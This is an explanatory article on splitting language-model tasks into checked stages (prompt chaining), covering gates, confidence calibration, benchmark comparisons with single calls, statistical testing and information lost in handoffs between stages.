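# Splitting one language model call into stages with intermediate checks

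## What splitting a model call into checked stages means

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Most people who use one give it a whole task in one request and accept the answer. Developers can instead split the task into ordered steps, give the model a separate instruction for each step, and save and check each result before the next step uses it. They usually call this prompt chaining or task decomposition. They do it partly hoping to get more correct answers and partly to find out where the process failed when an answer is wrong. Splitting a task can make it much easier to audit without making the answers more accurate, and sometimes it makes them less accurate.

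### Calls, tokens and context

A *call* is one request from a program to a model, together with the response. Models process text in *tokens*. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* explains that these can be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks, and gives the example of " tokenization", which splits into " token" and "ization". The model writes its response one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it.

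The *context window* limits how much text a model can use in one call. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines it as all the text a model can reference while generating a response, including the response itself. Hidden reasoning also takes up space, and OpenAI counts input, output and reasoning tokens towards the same maximum.

A model works only from what it learned in training and this context. It keeps no memory of the previous call. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", so a program that wants the second call to use the result of the first has to include that result in the second request. The program can also send an identifier that attaches the earlier conversation automatically, though OpenAI bills the earlier tokens as input again. The second call then has everything from the first in its context, so two calls don't necessarily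 give two separate views of the problem.

### The refund example

Take an invented case. A shop uses a model to answer refund requests. A customer writes that a lamp, $80 plus $10 for delivery, arrived two weeks ago, that the box is open, and that the lamp has to go back. Clause 4 of the shop's policy grants the full price for unopened goods within 30 days. Clause 5 grants the price less 15% for opened goods within the same period. The shop never refunds delivery. The work falls into four steps:

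| Stage | Output for the lamp | Assumed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Extract the order facts | $80 price, $10 delivery, 14 days since arrival, box open | 0.95 |
| 2. Pick the policy clause | Clause 5 | 0.92 |
| 3. Compute the amount | $80 × 0.85 = $68 | 0.98 |
| 4. Write the reply | A message offering $68 | 0.97 |

The accuracies are assumed rather than measured. Each is the share of cases in which a stage is right when all its inputs are right. Their product is about 0.83, so without checks to catch errors, about 17 in 100 requests go wrong at some stage.

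Each row of the table is a *stage*, one step of the task with its own instruction and recorded output. The *handoff* is what one stage passes to the next. Stage 2 might hand over only the clause number, or the clause's full wording, or both the wording and the customer's letter.

A *check* is a test of a stage's output. Code, a second model call, or a person can run it. For example, code can test whether an order number exists in the shop's database. On its own, a check only produces a verdict. It becomes a *gate* when a failure stops the run, repeats the stage, or sends the case to a person. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses the word "gate" for programmatic checks between steps, such as checking that a document outline meets certain criteria before the model writes the document.

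Checks also make mistakes. Suppose stage 2 wrongly picks clause 4, and the only check there confirms that the policy contains a clause 4. The check passes a wrong output, which is a *false acceptance*. Stage 3 then computes $80, the amount clause 4 grants, stage 4 writes the letter, and the customer gets $12 too much even though both later stages worked correctly. A *false rejection* is the opposite mistake, in which a check rejects a correct output, for example because it expects "$80" and finds "80 USD". To find the cause of such mistakes, the shop needs a *trace*, the stored record of every stage's input, output, check result and confidence. The letter alone doesn't show whether the model misread the order, chose the wrong clause or miscalculated the amount.

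### Origins

The idea came from crowdsourcing, where organisers of online piecework had long divided big jobs into small tasks for separate workers. Wu, Terry and Cai (2021) applied it to language models in *AI Chains*, released in October 2021. They defined chaining as breaking a task into steps that independent runs of a model can complete, with the output of one or more steps serving as input to the next. In May 2022, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) released *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, in which the model lists the easier subproblems of a hard problem and solves them in order, with each answer added to the next prompt. On SCAN, a test that asks for the translation of commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions, this raised the accuracy of the GPT-3 model code-davinci-002 from 16.2% to 99.7%. On GSM8K, a set of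 school mathematics problems, accuracy rose by only about 1.5 percentage points. Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) followed in October with *Decomposed Prompting*, which they modelled on software libraries. One prompt, the decomposer, lays out the sequence of sub-tasks, and a controlling program sends each to its own handler. The handler can be another prompt, a further decomposition, or ordinary code such as a search engine, and a developer can debug or replace it without changing the rest.

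### One output or separate calls

The shop could set up its four stages in two ways. It could get all four *in one output* by writing one prompt that lists the steps and tells the model to put each result under its own heading. Or it could run them *in separate calls*, with its program using the response from each stage to build the request for the next. The baseline for both is the *single call*, one request for the whole task that doesn't specify any stages.

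Gates need separate calls so that the program can hold back the later stages until stage 1 passes its check. If one call outputs all four stages, the program can still check the order facts, but the model has already used them to produce the amount and the letter.

The two arrangements also differ in what the model has in its context. In a single output, the model writes the reply to the customer with the full text of stages 1 to 3 in its context, including any mistakes. With separate calls, the developer decides what to include in each one, and leaving things out can help. Wu and colleagues had a model suggest remedies for three weaknesses in someone's presentation style, and used a separate run for each weakness so that the other two criticisms would not influence the suggestions. But the developer might leave out a fact that a later stage needs. Separate calls also take longer, and any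 text that several stages need must be sent and paid for several times.

Zhou and colleagues used both arrangements. For SCAN, they wrote one prompt to break down each command and another to translate the parts. For GSM8K, they put the breakdown and the solution in a single output, but noted that two prompts might work better.

Khot and colleagues directly compared separate prompts with a single prompt. The task was to take the letter at a given position from each word of a name and join the letters, so position 4 in "Herbert Alexander Simon" gives "b x o". In one condition, separate prompts split the name into words, numbered the letters, picked out the right one and joined the results. In a "rolled out" control, one prompt led the model through exactly the same steps in one output. With the GPT-3 model text-davinci-002, the separate prompts did better. Their accuracy also stayed close to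 100% on names of four and five words, while the accuracy of the one-output versions dropped noticeably. On a second task, reversing lists with the weaker davinci-001, the rolled-out version failed, which Khot and colleagues attributed to a prompt that had become too long and convoluted.

This result doesn't prove that separate calls are better in general. Each separate prompt had its own worked examples of one small skill, and those examples may account for as much of the gain as the separation does. Neither condition contained a gate. The model also had trouble finding the third letter of a word, so its results are a poor guide to how the models of late 2026 would perform.

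### Stages and free reasoning

Models can also work through problems step by step without being split into stages. *Chain-of-thought* prompting gets a model to write intermediate steps before its answer, and the reasoning models described in OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* generate such a chain internally. Unlike predefined stages, these steps can change in number and order from one run to the next, because the model generates them for each case. Reasoning about the lamp might mention clause 5 early, late, or not at all, so a program has no fixed place to look for the clause and test it.

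Often the model's reasoning isn't available to read. OpenAI's interface returns it in encrypted form by default, and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that several current Claude models may decline requests to write out their reasoning.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that a chain of thought writes out intermediate steps without enforcing that one validly follows from another. The text can be fluent and consistent and still have no causal connection to the final answer. They distinguish reasoning, which proposes the next step, from process control, which decides whether to accept it, verify it or go back. By that standard, dividing one output into stages without checking them adds little beyond labels. Chain-of-thought reasoning can be combined with checked stages. Each of the four refund calls can reason freely,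 as long as it records a result in a form that the next stage and the check can use.

### Measuring confidence

A stage can also record how likely its output is to be right. The simplest such figure is *stated confidence*, a probability or grade that the model writes about its own output. Stated confidence can be judged on two separate properties. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 95% of the outputs marked 95% should be right. *Discrimination* is how well the figure ranks right outputs above wrong ones, whatever its absolute level.

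Suppose the shop has people mark 200 outputs of stage 2, and the model used only two confidence levels:

| Stated confidence | Outputs | Right | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 120 | 100 | 83.3% | 11.7 points |
| 70% | 80 | 52 | 65% | 5 points |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of outputs in each confidence band. Here it is (120/200) × 0.117 + (80/200) × 0.05 = 0.07 + 0.02 = 0.09. The model was overconfident at both levels, by nine percentage points on average.

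The usual measure of discrimination is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 152 right and 48 wrong outputs make 7,296 pairs. The right output scores higher in 2,800 pairs and lower in 1,040, and the other 3,456 are ties. The AUROC is therefore (2,800 + 1,728) / 7,296, or about 0.62, which is not much better than guessing.

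A well-calibrated model can still discriminate poorly. If the shop relabels every 95% as 83.3% and every 70% as 65%, the ECE on these outputs falls to zero, but the AUROC stays at 0.62 because the ranking doesn't change. A model that assigned 76% to all 200 outputs would also have an ECE of zero, since 152 of 200 is 76%, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

A gate depends on how the labels rank the clauses. If the shop accepts every clause marked 95% and sends the rest to a person, it accepts 20 wrong clauses and sends 52 correct ones for review. Relabelling changes neither number, as long as the threshold moves with the labels.

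### What developers' guidance claims

Most developers have probably seen the case for stages in vendors' documentation. An older Anthropic guide, *Chain complex prompts for stronger performance*, lists three benefits. Accuracy should rise because each subtask gets the model's "full attention", instructions and outputs should be clearer because subtasks are simpler, and faults should be easier to find and fix. The guide recommends giving each subtask one objective and putting labelled tags around whatever passes between prompts.

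The guide supports these claims with worked examples rather than measurements, and one of the examples doesn't match the guide's description of it. In that example, a single call has to review a software contract and draft an email to the vendor with concerns and proposed changes. According to the guide, the email leaves out the proposed changes, but the email shown asks the vendor to amend Section 7, demands 99.99% uptime and proposes a liability cap of 12 months' fees.

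Anthropic now makes a more modest case for chaining, without promising a general gain in accuracy. In *Prompting best practices*, it says current Claude models handle most multistep reasoning internally, and it recommends explicit chaining when a developer needs to inspect intermediate outputs or enforce a particular pipeline.

There is at least some early evidence from users that splitting a call into stages makes it easier to trace. Wu and colleagues had 20 people do a writing task or make French flashcards, once with a chain of prompts and once with a plain text box, both running on the 137-billion-parameter model LaMDA. Participants found the chain more transparent and easier to control, and some debugged it by running single steps on their own, which Wu and colleagues liken to unit testing in software. Participants also got better results with the chain about 82% of the time. But they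 could edit the intermediate results as they went, so that figure measures a person and a chain working together and may not apply to an unattended pipeline.

Other claims have no evidence. *Functional Scaffolding for LLM Solutions* (ganesh s, 2026), an opinion piece on the developer site DZone, assigns 25, 30, 25 and 18.6 points of confidence to four checkpoints in a mathematics task and adds them up to a "total math confidence" of 98.6%. The article reports no test, and there is no reason to think that confidence adds up this way.

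Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes chaining as a trade of speed for accuracy and says a well-tuned single call is enough for many applications. Its most useful advice is to add complexity only when it demonstrably improves outcomes. To follow that advice, the refund shop would run the single call and the four stages on the same letters and count the mistakes.

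## Testing whether stages beat a single call

Multiplying the four accuracies assumed for the refund example gave a success rate of about 83%. Suppose the shop also tries a single call, which handles 86% of the letters correctly. The single call is about three points better overall, even though each stage is more accurate than the single call. To match it, four equally accurate stages would each have to be right 96.3% of the time, and ten stages would each have to be right 98.5% of the time.

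### When the product rule fails

Multiplying the stages' accuracies gives the accuracy of the whole pipeline if every stage has to be right and errors at different stages are independent. Real pipelines often meet neither condition.

Errors tend to cluster, because a rambling letter that confuses the extraction stage may also confuse the choice of clause. Suppose the shop measured each stage separately, feeding it correct inputs. If all the errors fall on the same few letters, the pipeline is right 92% of the time, as often as its weakest stage. If no letter causes an error at more than one stage, the pipeline is right 82% of the time. The same four accuracies could therefore put the pipeline well above or well below the single call.

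An average can also hide a step that nearly always fails. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested models on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places. With 13 pieces a side, the solution takes 195 moves. A model that always missed two of those moves and got the rest right would have an average accuracy of 99%. Applied to that average, the product rule would predict success in about 13% of runs, but the model would never finish. OpenAI's o4-mini came fairly close to this pattern. It made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones.

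An error in one stage doesn't always make the final answer wrong. If stage 1 reads 14 days as 16, the lamp is still within the 30-day limit and the refund is still $68. A later stage may also correct an error if it has enough information to detect it.

Splitting the task also changes how accurately the model does each step. The model might pick the right clause 85% of the time in the middle of a long answer and 92% of the time when that is its only job. But a handoff can lose information that a later stage needs. In *The Decomposition Tax* (2026), this lowered gemma-4-12B's score on a mathematics test by 37 points.

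*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to prefer a single call. It uses Y for the right answer, C for the full context and M for the message that one stage passes to the next. Because the model produces M from C, M can't carry more information about Y than C does. This is the data processing inequality, I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M). An ideal single call could produce M itself and continue from there, so its lowest achievable error rate is no higher than that of the stages.

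The proof applies to ideal predictors, but actual models make poor use of long or messy contexts. It also doesn't cover a stage that adds new information, such as a lookup in the shop's order database.

### Comparisons that favour the single call

Tran and Kiela then tested this with questions that require linking several facts. In the staged version, a planner broke the question into steps, separate calls worked through them in order, and a last call combined the results. Both versions had the same cap on thinking tokens, which a model uses for intermediate reasoning. With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single call scored 41.8% and the staged version 37.9%, averaged over Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and two Gemini 2.5 models. The gap was about the same at 10,000. The staged version scored higher only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

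Stages did beat a single call when Tran and Kiela damaged the context badly enough. Qwen3-30B did better in stages when they replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones. That result fits the theory, but few developers work with input that damaged.

Many comparisons don't equalise the effort, and the choice of baseline can then decide the result. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, Prajapati and Mohite (2026) compared a five-role pipeline with a direct prompt and a two-call method, running the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a local computer. The five roles were to restate the task, plan, solve the problem, check the solution and write the final answer. In the two-call method, the model solved the problem and then looked for errors.

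On 500 GSM8K problems, the direct prompt scored 75.0%, the five roles 82.0% and the two calls 86.2%. An earlier version of the pipeline, in which the roles exchanged JSON (a structured data format), scored 45.0% on 200 problems. The model often wrote malformed JSON, which the program passed on to the next role.

The two-stage version scored higher than both the direct prompt and the five roles, but its first call alone also did, at 85.4%. The second call fixed five answers and broke one. The five roles scored higher than the direct prompt but lower than that first call. Since the direct prompt was also a single call, the ten-point difference between it and the first call can't be due to stages and presumably comes from the wording.

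On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, the direct prompt scored 96.3% and the plain-text roles 81.7%. In the two-call method, the second call fixed four programs but broke 51, lowering accuracy from 95.1% to 66.5%. Its prompt instructed the model always to present a final function, so the model rewrote code that already worked. When Prajapati and Mohite removed that instruction, the second call fixed two programs and broke none.

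A simple technical fault can also make a staged run fail. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six models to analyse 12 years of public appointment records from New Brunswick, Canada. The work had five steps: merging the files, finding reappointments, summarising them by department and year, fitting a regression, and drawing a chart. Each model wrote either one script for all five steps or five scripts in response to five prompts. Cui and Alexander tested several temperature settings, which control how random the output is, and ran each configuration ten times, for a total of 480 attempts.

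Gemini Flash 3 completed every single-script run and none of the five-step runs. Every five-step run stopped at step 2 because the script handled a file path incorrectly. Since the same fault caused every failure, these runs are little evidence of how well the model can analyse data. Cui and Alexander allowed no retries, and the runs might well have finished if a gate had sent the error message back to the model for a new script.

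A run can also finish and give a wrong answer. The human analyst found no statistically significant relationship, and so did every five-step run that reached the regression. But a few single-script runs produced estimates that could have led to the opposite conclusion. The experiment covers only one task, but it shows why a team should count stopped runs and wrong answers separately.

### A near tie, and what a perfect first stage would add

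*RVG-Bench* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can find the moment in a video that answers an indirect request, such as the action that caused a burglar to fall. The task seems to split naturally into working out what happened and then finding when. The score is the overlap between the predicted and correct stretches of video, divided by the total time the two cover, and averaged over 1,890 requests.

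Across 15 models, the average was 26.5 out of 100 for a direct answer, 26.9 for reasoning and answering in one output, and 27.0 for two separate steps. The average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning in one output | Two steps | Correct description supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43.2 | 44.4 | 49.8 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 47.0 | 49.6 | 44.6 | 59.1 |
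| GPT-5.5 | 38.4 | 38.5 | 38.6 | 53.6 |
| Average of 15 | 26.5 | 26.9 | 27.0 | 36.8 |

The last column comes from replacing the first stage's output with a correct, human-checked description of the event. This raised the average by about ten points. Much of the potential benefit of splitting therefore depends on a first stage that the models can't yet do reliably. Even with the correct description, most models were bad at finding the right moment. The ten points may overstate what a better first stage could achieve, since the human-checked description contains helpful details as well as the right answer.

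A developer can run the same experiment on any pipeline. If the refund shop gives stage 3 the correct clause by hand and the final amounts hardly improve, there is little point in working on stage 2.

Splitting the call helped slightly more on requests that needed several inferences. Two steps did better than reasoning in one output for 10 of the 15 models on those requests and for 6 of the 15 on simpler ones. The average gain on the harder requests was only 0.83 points.

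### Where splitting wins

The clearest gains come from tasks where the model must produce a lot of interdependent output. In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues (2026) describe a system for customer-service software at Microsoft. An administrator writes a rule in ordinary language, and the system turns it into a workflow file with conditions, actions and the order in which they run. Their full system used one call to select the relevant vocabulary and examples and a second to write a compact description of the workflow. Ordinary code, which they call a compiler, then expanded the description into the final file.

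They ran four arrangements on the same 635 synthetic rules. The figures are the percentages of workflows that a Claude Opus 4.6 judge accepted as valid:

| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.3-chat | GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 66.8 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 84.1 |
| Two calls, no compiler | 71.5 | 75.3 | 84.3 | 80.5 |
| One call and compiler | 65.2 | 77.2 | 82.4 | 88.8 |
| Two calls and compiler | 64.6 | 80.6 | 84.1 | 88.8 |

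The full system gained 24 points on GPT-5.3-chat, between four and five on GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, and nothing on GPT-4.1. It used about 56% as many tokens as the single call, because the second prompt contained only the material the first had selected.

But a single model call with the compiler did nearly as well, and for Opus 4.6, adding the selection call made no difference to accuracy. Much of the gain therefore came from handing mechanical work to code. The refund shop could do the same by having a program calculate the 15% deduction. Iyer and colleagues also tried having the model write a plan and then fill it in, but this consistently failed because the model still dropped parts of the workflow when filling in the plan.

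The case for stages is stronger on very long tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, the accuracy of models working in a single call had collapsed beyond five or six disks.

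Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini for each move, giving the model the strategy, the previous move and the current position. They sampled several answers and accepted one when it led every other answer by three votes. They also threw out responses that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these were more often wrong. The system finished the puzzle without errors.

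Voting made this possible. If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one possible wrong answer, the right one gets k votes ahead first with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). The model made roughly one error per 1,000 answers. At that rate, a million correct moves in a row would be practically impossible without voting. With a required lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, and the whole run succeeds about 99.9% of the time.

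Small stages make voting practical. If each call made 1,000 moves, only about 37% of responses would be entirely correct, and the system would need many more samples, each a thousand times longer. In the formulas of Meyerson and colleagues, the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

This success depended on knowing the right strategy in advance, and a short computer program could have solved the same puzzle. It also depended on errors being mostly independent between samples. On the hard moves of Checkers Jumping, repeated samples tend to give the same wrong answer, so more votes don't help. With 13 pieces a side, o4-mini failed all 50 runs using one call per move and voting. Pushkin and Abbé raised the success rate to 76% by having the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, which gave it a chance to notice that a move led nowhere.

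In the puzzle experiments, one call per move generally beat a single call for the whole puzzle. On larger puzzles, however, GPT-5.2 did better when it could make any number of moves before each restart, so the smallest possible stage isn't always best, even on long tasks.

### Do reasoning models still benefit?

Prompts that ask for steps within one output add little once a model reasons by itself. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) compared eight prompting techniques on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. For eight models without reasoning, asking for a plan or for step-by-step work raised accuracy by about four to five points. For four open-weight configurations with reasoning, such prompts changed accuracy by at most about half a point. Turning on reasoning had a larger effect for at least some models, adding 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.

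This agrees fairly well with earlier results in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025). On difficult science questions, a step-by-step prompt raised the scores of o3-mini and o4-mini by about three points each and lowered Gemini Flash 2.5's by about three. Responses took 20% to 80% longer with the prompt.

The measured gain also depends on whether the single call can work through the problem before answering. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, tested Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off. When they asked it for only the final answer to a mathematics question, it still wrote a long response 79% of the time. Step-by-step prompting beat this baseline by 2.7 points. When they instead began the answer for the model and cut it off after 16 tokens, which left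 no room for working, step-by-step prompting beat the baseline by 16.0 points.

A team that compares its stages with a single call that can't reason before answering will overstate the benefit of the stages. A fair comparison uses the single call the team would otherwise run, with reasoning on if that is the normal setting.

Separate calls can include code, gates and different information at each stage, so they may still help. The evidence on stronger models is mixed. Gemini-3-Pro gained five points from two steps on RVG-Bench, while GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing. At Microsoft, the weakest model didn't benefit from the full system.

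Software agents are a looser comparison because they choose their own actions instead of following fixed stages. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compares a simple and a more elaborate program for running a model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The elaborate program's advantage fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports a similarly small gap for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 76.8% with a program of about 100 lines and 77.6% with a much larger one. A large gain on an older model is a poor reason to keep a pipeline after an upgrade, so the shop should repeat the test.

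### Running the test

The shop needs a set of letters whose correct refunds are known and that it didn't use while writing the prompts. It should run both versions on every letter, with the same model, reasoning setting and policy text. If the stages can use a calculator, the single call should have one too, so that the calculator doesn't explain any difference in the results. The shop should also put similar effort into both sets of prompts, because two single calls in Prajapati and Mohite's experiment differed by ten points.

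Suppose it runs 200 letters and gets these results:

| | Single call right | Single call wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stages right | 152 | 14 |
| Stages wrong | 20 | 14 |

The single call is right on 172 letters (86%) and the stages on 166 (83%). *McNemar's test* ignores the letters on which both versions are right or both are wrong, because they don't help to choose between them. On the other 34, the stages are right on 14 and the single call on 20. If the two versions were equally accurate, each of these letters would be equally likely to favor either one. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 20 would then occur about 39% of the time, so p = 0.39.

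The three-point gap does not show which version is better. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from the stages being almost nine points worse to almost three points better. If the true gap were three points and the versions disagreed as often as they did in this test, the shop would need about 1,500 letters for an 80% chance of detecting it.

On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 correctly only with the single call and 72 correctly only with stages. The test gives p < 0.001, which is clear evidence that the single call did better on that set. For the second call that fixed five GSM8K answers and made one correct answer wrong, p = 0.22, so there is no good evidence that it helped.

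A high p-value doesn't prove that two versions are equally good, either. To show equivalence, the shop should decide beforehand how large a difference it would ignore, then check whether the confidence interval fits within that margin. Iyer and colleagues chose a margin of five points and found that GPT-5.3-chat with the full system was equivalent to GPT-5.2 in a single call, with a difference of 0.8 points and a 90% interval from −2.0 to +3.6. The shop's 90% interval extends to nearly eight points in favour of the single call, so the shop couldn't claim equivalence with a five-point margin.

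If the shop runs each of the 200 letters ten times, it still has only 200 independent letters. The repeats help measure how much the results vary between runs, but before comparing the stages with the single call, the shop should combine them into one result per letter, for example by taking the majority outcome.

Accuracy also has to be weighed against cost. The simplest measure divides the total cost of a run by the number of correct answers, and the same can be done with time. Prajapati and Mohite's averages for GSM8K give:

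| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Tokens per correct answer | Seconds per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 75.0% | 295 | 393 | 6.3 |
| Two calls | 86.2% | 416 | 483 | 7.5 |
| Five roles, plain text | 82.0% | 3,098 | 3,778 | 37.1 |
| Five roles, JSON | 45.0% | 8,688 | 19,307 | 127.8 |

The five plain-text roles used almost eight times as many tokens per correct answer as the two calls. Anyone paying for a commercial model should price input and output tokens separately, because stages often send the same text several times.

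This measure counts wasted computation as the only harm from a wrong answer. If correcting a wrong refund costs the shop $10, three percentage points of accuracy save an average of 30 cents a letter, which may be far more than the extra calls cost.

Gates add a third outcome, since a letter sent to a person is neither a correct automatic answer nor a wrong one. The shop can count these letters separately, or score the final refund after the person has handled the letter and add the person's time to the cost. If it leaves them out of the stages' score, the stages will look more accurate than they are, because the single call will still be scored on many of the hardest letters that the gate removed.

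## Choosing where to cut and what each stage sees

Splitting a call into stages can lower accuracy simply because a handoff leaves out something a later stage needs. Bu, Peng and colleagues measured this loss in *The Decomposition Tax* (September 2026), using 21 open-weight models with 1 billion to 24 billion parameters. The problems came from GSM-Hard, a harder rewrite of GSM8K, and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Each comparison ran both versions of a pipeline on the same 200 problems.

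### What handoffs lose

Bu and colleagues' main pipeline had four stages. The first listed the numbers in the problem and what the problem asked for, a later one wrote the arithmetic expressions, and the last gave the answer. In one version, each stage after the first received only the previous stage's output. In the other, they *re-grounded* those stages, meaning that each also received the original problem. Both versions used the same instructions and limit on output length.

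On MATH-500, gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% of the problems with the handoffs alone and 55.5% with re-grounding, so the handoffs had lowered its score by 40.5 points. This was the largest loss in the main tests. Of the 20 models compared on this pipeline, 17 had a loss clearly above zero on MATH-500, and 16 did on GSM-Hard.

A single call did better still, at 79.5%. Where a single call beat the bare handoffs by more than five points, re-grounding recovered a median of 63% of the gap. But the re-grounded four-stage pipeline beat the single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons, and the single call's true accuracy may be higher because some calls ran out of output tokens. A developer who uses re-grounding therefore still needs a reason other than accuracy to split the task.

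A stage can cause later errors by leaving out how the numbers in a problem are related. In one invented example, the problem is "Sam is 12, which is three times Lena's age two years ago. How old is Lena now?" If the first stage passes on only the question and the numbers 12, 3 and 2, the next stage's input doesn't show that it should divide 12 by 3 and then add 2. If it subtracts 2 instead, it gets a plausible age, and nothing in its input reveals the mistake.

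Re-grounding also makes the prompt longer, so Bu and colleagues tested whether length alone would help. On GSM-Hard, they kept the problem's layout but replaced its words with underscores, leaving at most one word visible. This placebo added at least 60% as many tokens as real re-grounding, but it lowered the accuracy of the three models tested by 0.5 to 1 point. Showing half of the problem recovered almost none of the loss, and showing three quarters recovered 15% to 40% of it. The experiment doesn't settle whether the bare pipeline could have matched re-grounding by using the extra tokens for more reasoning.

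### Keeping the relationships

A three-stage pipeline let Bu and colleagues separate what a handoff contains from how the model writes it. They changed one stage's instruction in two ways. The stage passed on either just the numbers and the question or also "every relationship stated between them", and it wrote either prose or a list. The table gives the accuracy that gemma-3-12B lost on MATH-500, measured as the gain from re-grounding:

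| What the stage passes on | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and question | 11.5 points | 36.5 points |
| Numbers, question and relationships | 4.5 points | 7.0 points |

The list hurt the results mainly when the relationships were missing, probably because a sentence about Sam and Lena is more likely than a list of numbers to mention how their ages are related when the instruction doesn't ask for it.

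Across nine models on MATH-500, keeping the relationships reduced the average loss by 6.3 points, and writing prose reduced it by 5.2. When the output had to be a list, the relationships clause helped all nine models. It also helped three of four models on GSM-Hard, where whether the output was prose or a list made little difference for most models.

Part of the loss from the short list came from the mathematical wording of the instructions. When Bu and colleagues reworded the three-stage pipeline without mathematical vocabulary, the loss shrank by 11.5 to 35 points on each of the seven models that had shown it. Similar rewording of a four-stage pipeline didn't help gemma-3-12B. The relationships clause is easy to try, but its effect on another pipeline is hard to predict.

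### Re-grounding after the loss

If only one stage can see the original problem again, a later stage can be a better choice than an early one, even though everything later depends on the early stage. Bu and colleagues tested this with gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, using a pipeline whose first handoff restated the whole problem and whose second reduced it to a list. Showing the problem again to every stage raised accuracy by 25.0 points. Showing it only to the third stage, which received the list, raised accuracy by 23.5 points, while showing it only to the second stage, which wrote the list, lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

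Re-grounding the third stage worked better than re-grounding the second for all seven models on both problem sets. On MATH-500, all seven models scored 0.5 to 7 points lower with the second stage re-grounded than with no re-grounding. The second stage already had a full restatement of the problem and still had to write a short list, so another copy of the problem couldn't get through to the third stage, which needed it.

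Bu and colleagues originally planned to build a classifier that would identify, from the prompts alone, which stage needs re-grounding, and they registered their predictions before testing them. They expected a lossy handoff to hurt a stage that could output only arithmetic expressions, but not one that could reason step by step. On GSM-Hard, re-grounding improved gemma-3-12B's score by 46.0 points when the stage could reason step by step and by 9.0 when it could output only expressions, so a stage that can reason can evidently still lack the facts it needs.

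Other predictions failed too. Bu and colleagues expected pipelines that restated the problem to lose almost nothing, but Qwen3-4B lost 34 points on MATH-500 with one such pipeline. They also expected the loss to have the same causes in newer models, but while the content and form of the handoff mattered most for most of the older models, the next stage's ability to reason step by step mattered more for gemma-4-12B. The finding about where to re-ground held for all three of the newest models tested, so it is a better guide than any of their theories about which stages lose accuracy.

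### Handoffs outside mathematics

Both main problem sets are mathematical, and the loss may be smaller on other kinds of tasks. Bu and colleagues found a smaller loss on LastLetter, a letter-manipulation task, than on MATH-500 in all four available comparisons, though these cover only two small models. For Qwen2.5-7B with a short list, the loss was 27.0 points on MATH-500 and 7.5 on LastLetter.

*The Decomposition Tax* also cites an earlier measurement from *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023). On four question-answering tasks, a Claude model averaged 85.6% when it answered its subquestions in one context and 81.8% when it answered each in a new one. Using new contexts changed both the number of calls and what each call could see, so lost information may not explain the whole difference.

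Handoffs lose information in practical work as well. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, includes a system in which a coordinating model delegates the coding to sub-agents. In 29 of 292 builds, the coordinator had a required field name but never passed it on. Among the compliance review builds, the affected ones averaged 0.18 and the others 0.44, though the affected builds may also have been harder.

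Better handoff instructions can't preserve something the model hasn't worked out yet. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had models play small text games with hidden rules. In one arrangement, eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. In the other, a single agent played all eight lives and kept its full history. In the last four lives, gpt-6.1-sol reached the goal 57% of the time with notes and 74% with the full history.

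Most of this loss came from basing each note on the previous one. When the writer could read the full record of earlier lives, notes of the same length recovered 70% of the lost score for gpt-6.1-sol and 82% for gpt-6-astra, on the ten games where each model had lost the most. More elaborate instructions for the notes made little difference. gpt-6.1-sol lost almost nothing on games it could solve within two lives.

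An instruction to keep the relationships in a mathematics problem can work because the problem states them. The rules of Liu's games might take several lives to discover, and until then there is no way to tell which observations a summary should pass on. A developer should therefore end a stage after the model has settled something, and write any later summary from the original record.

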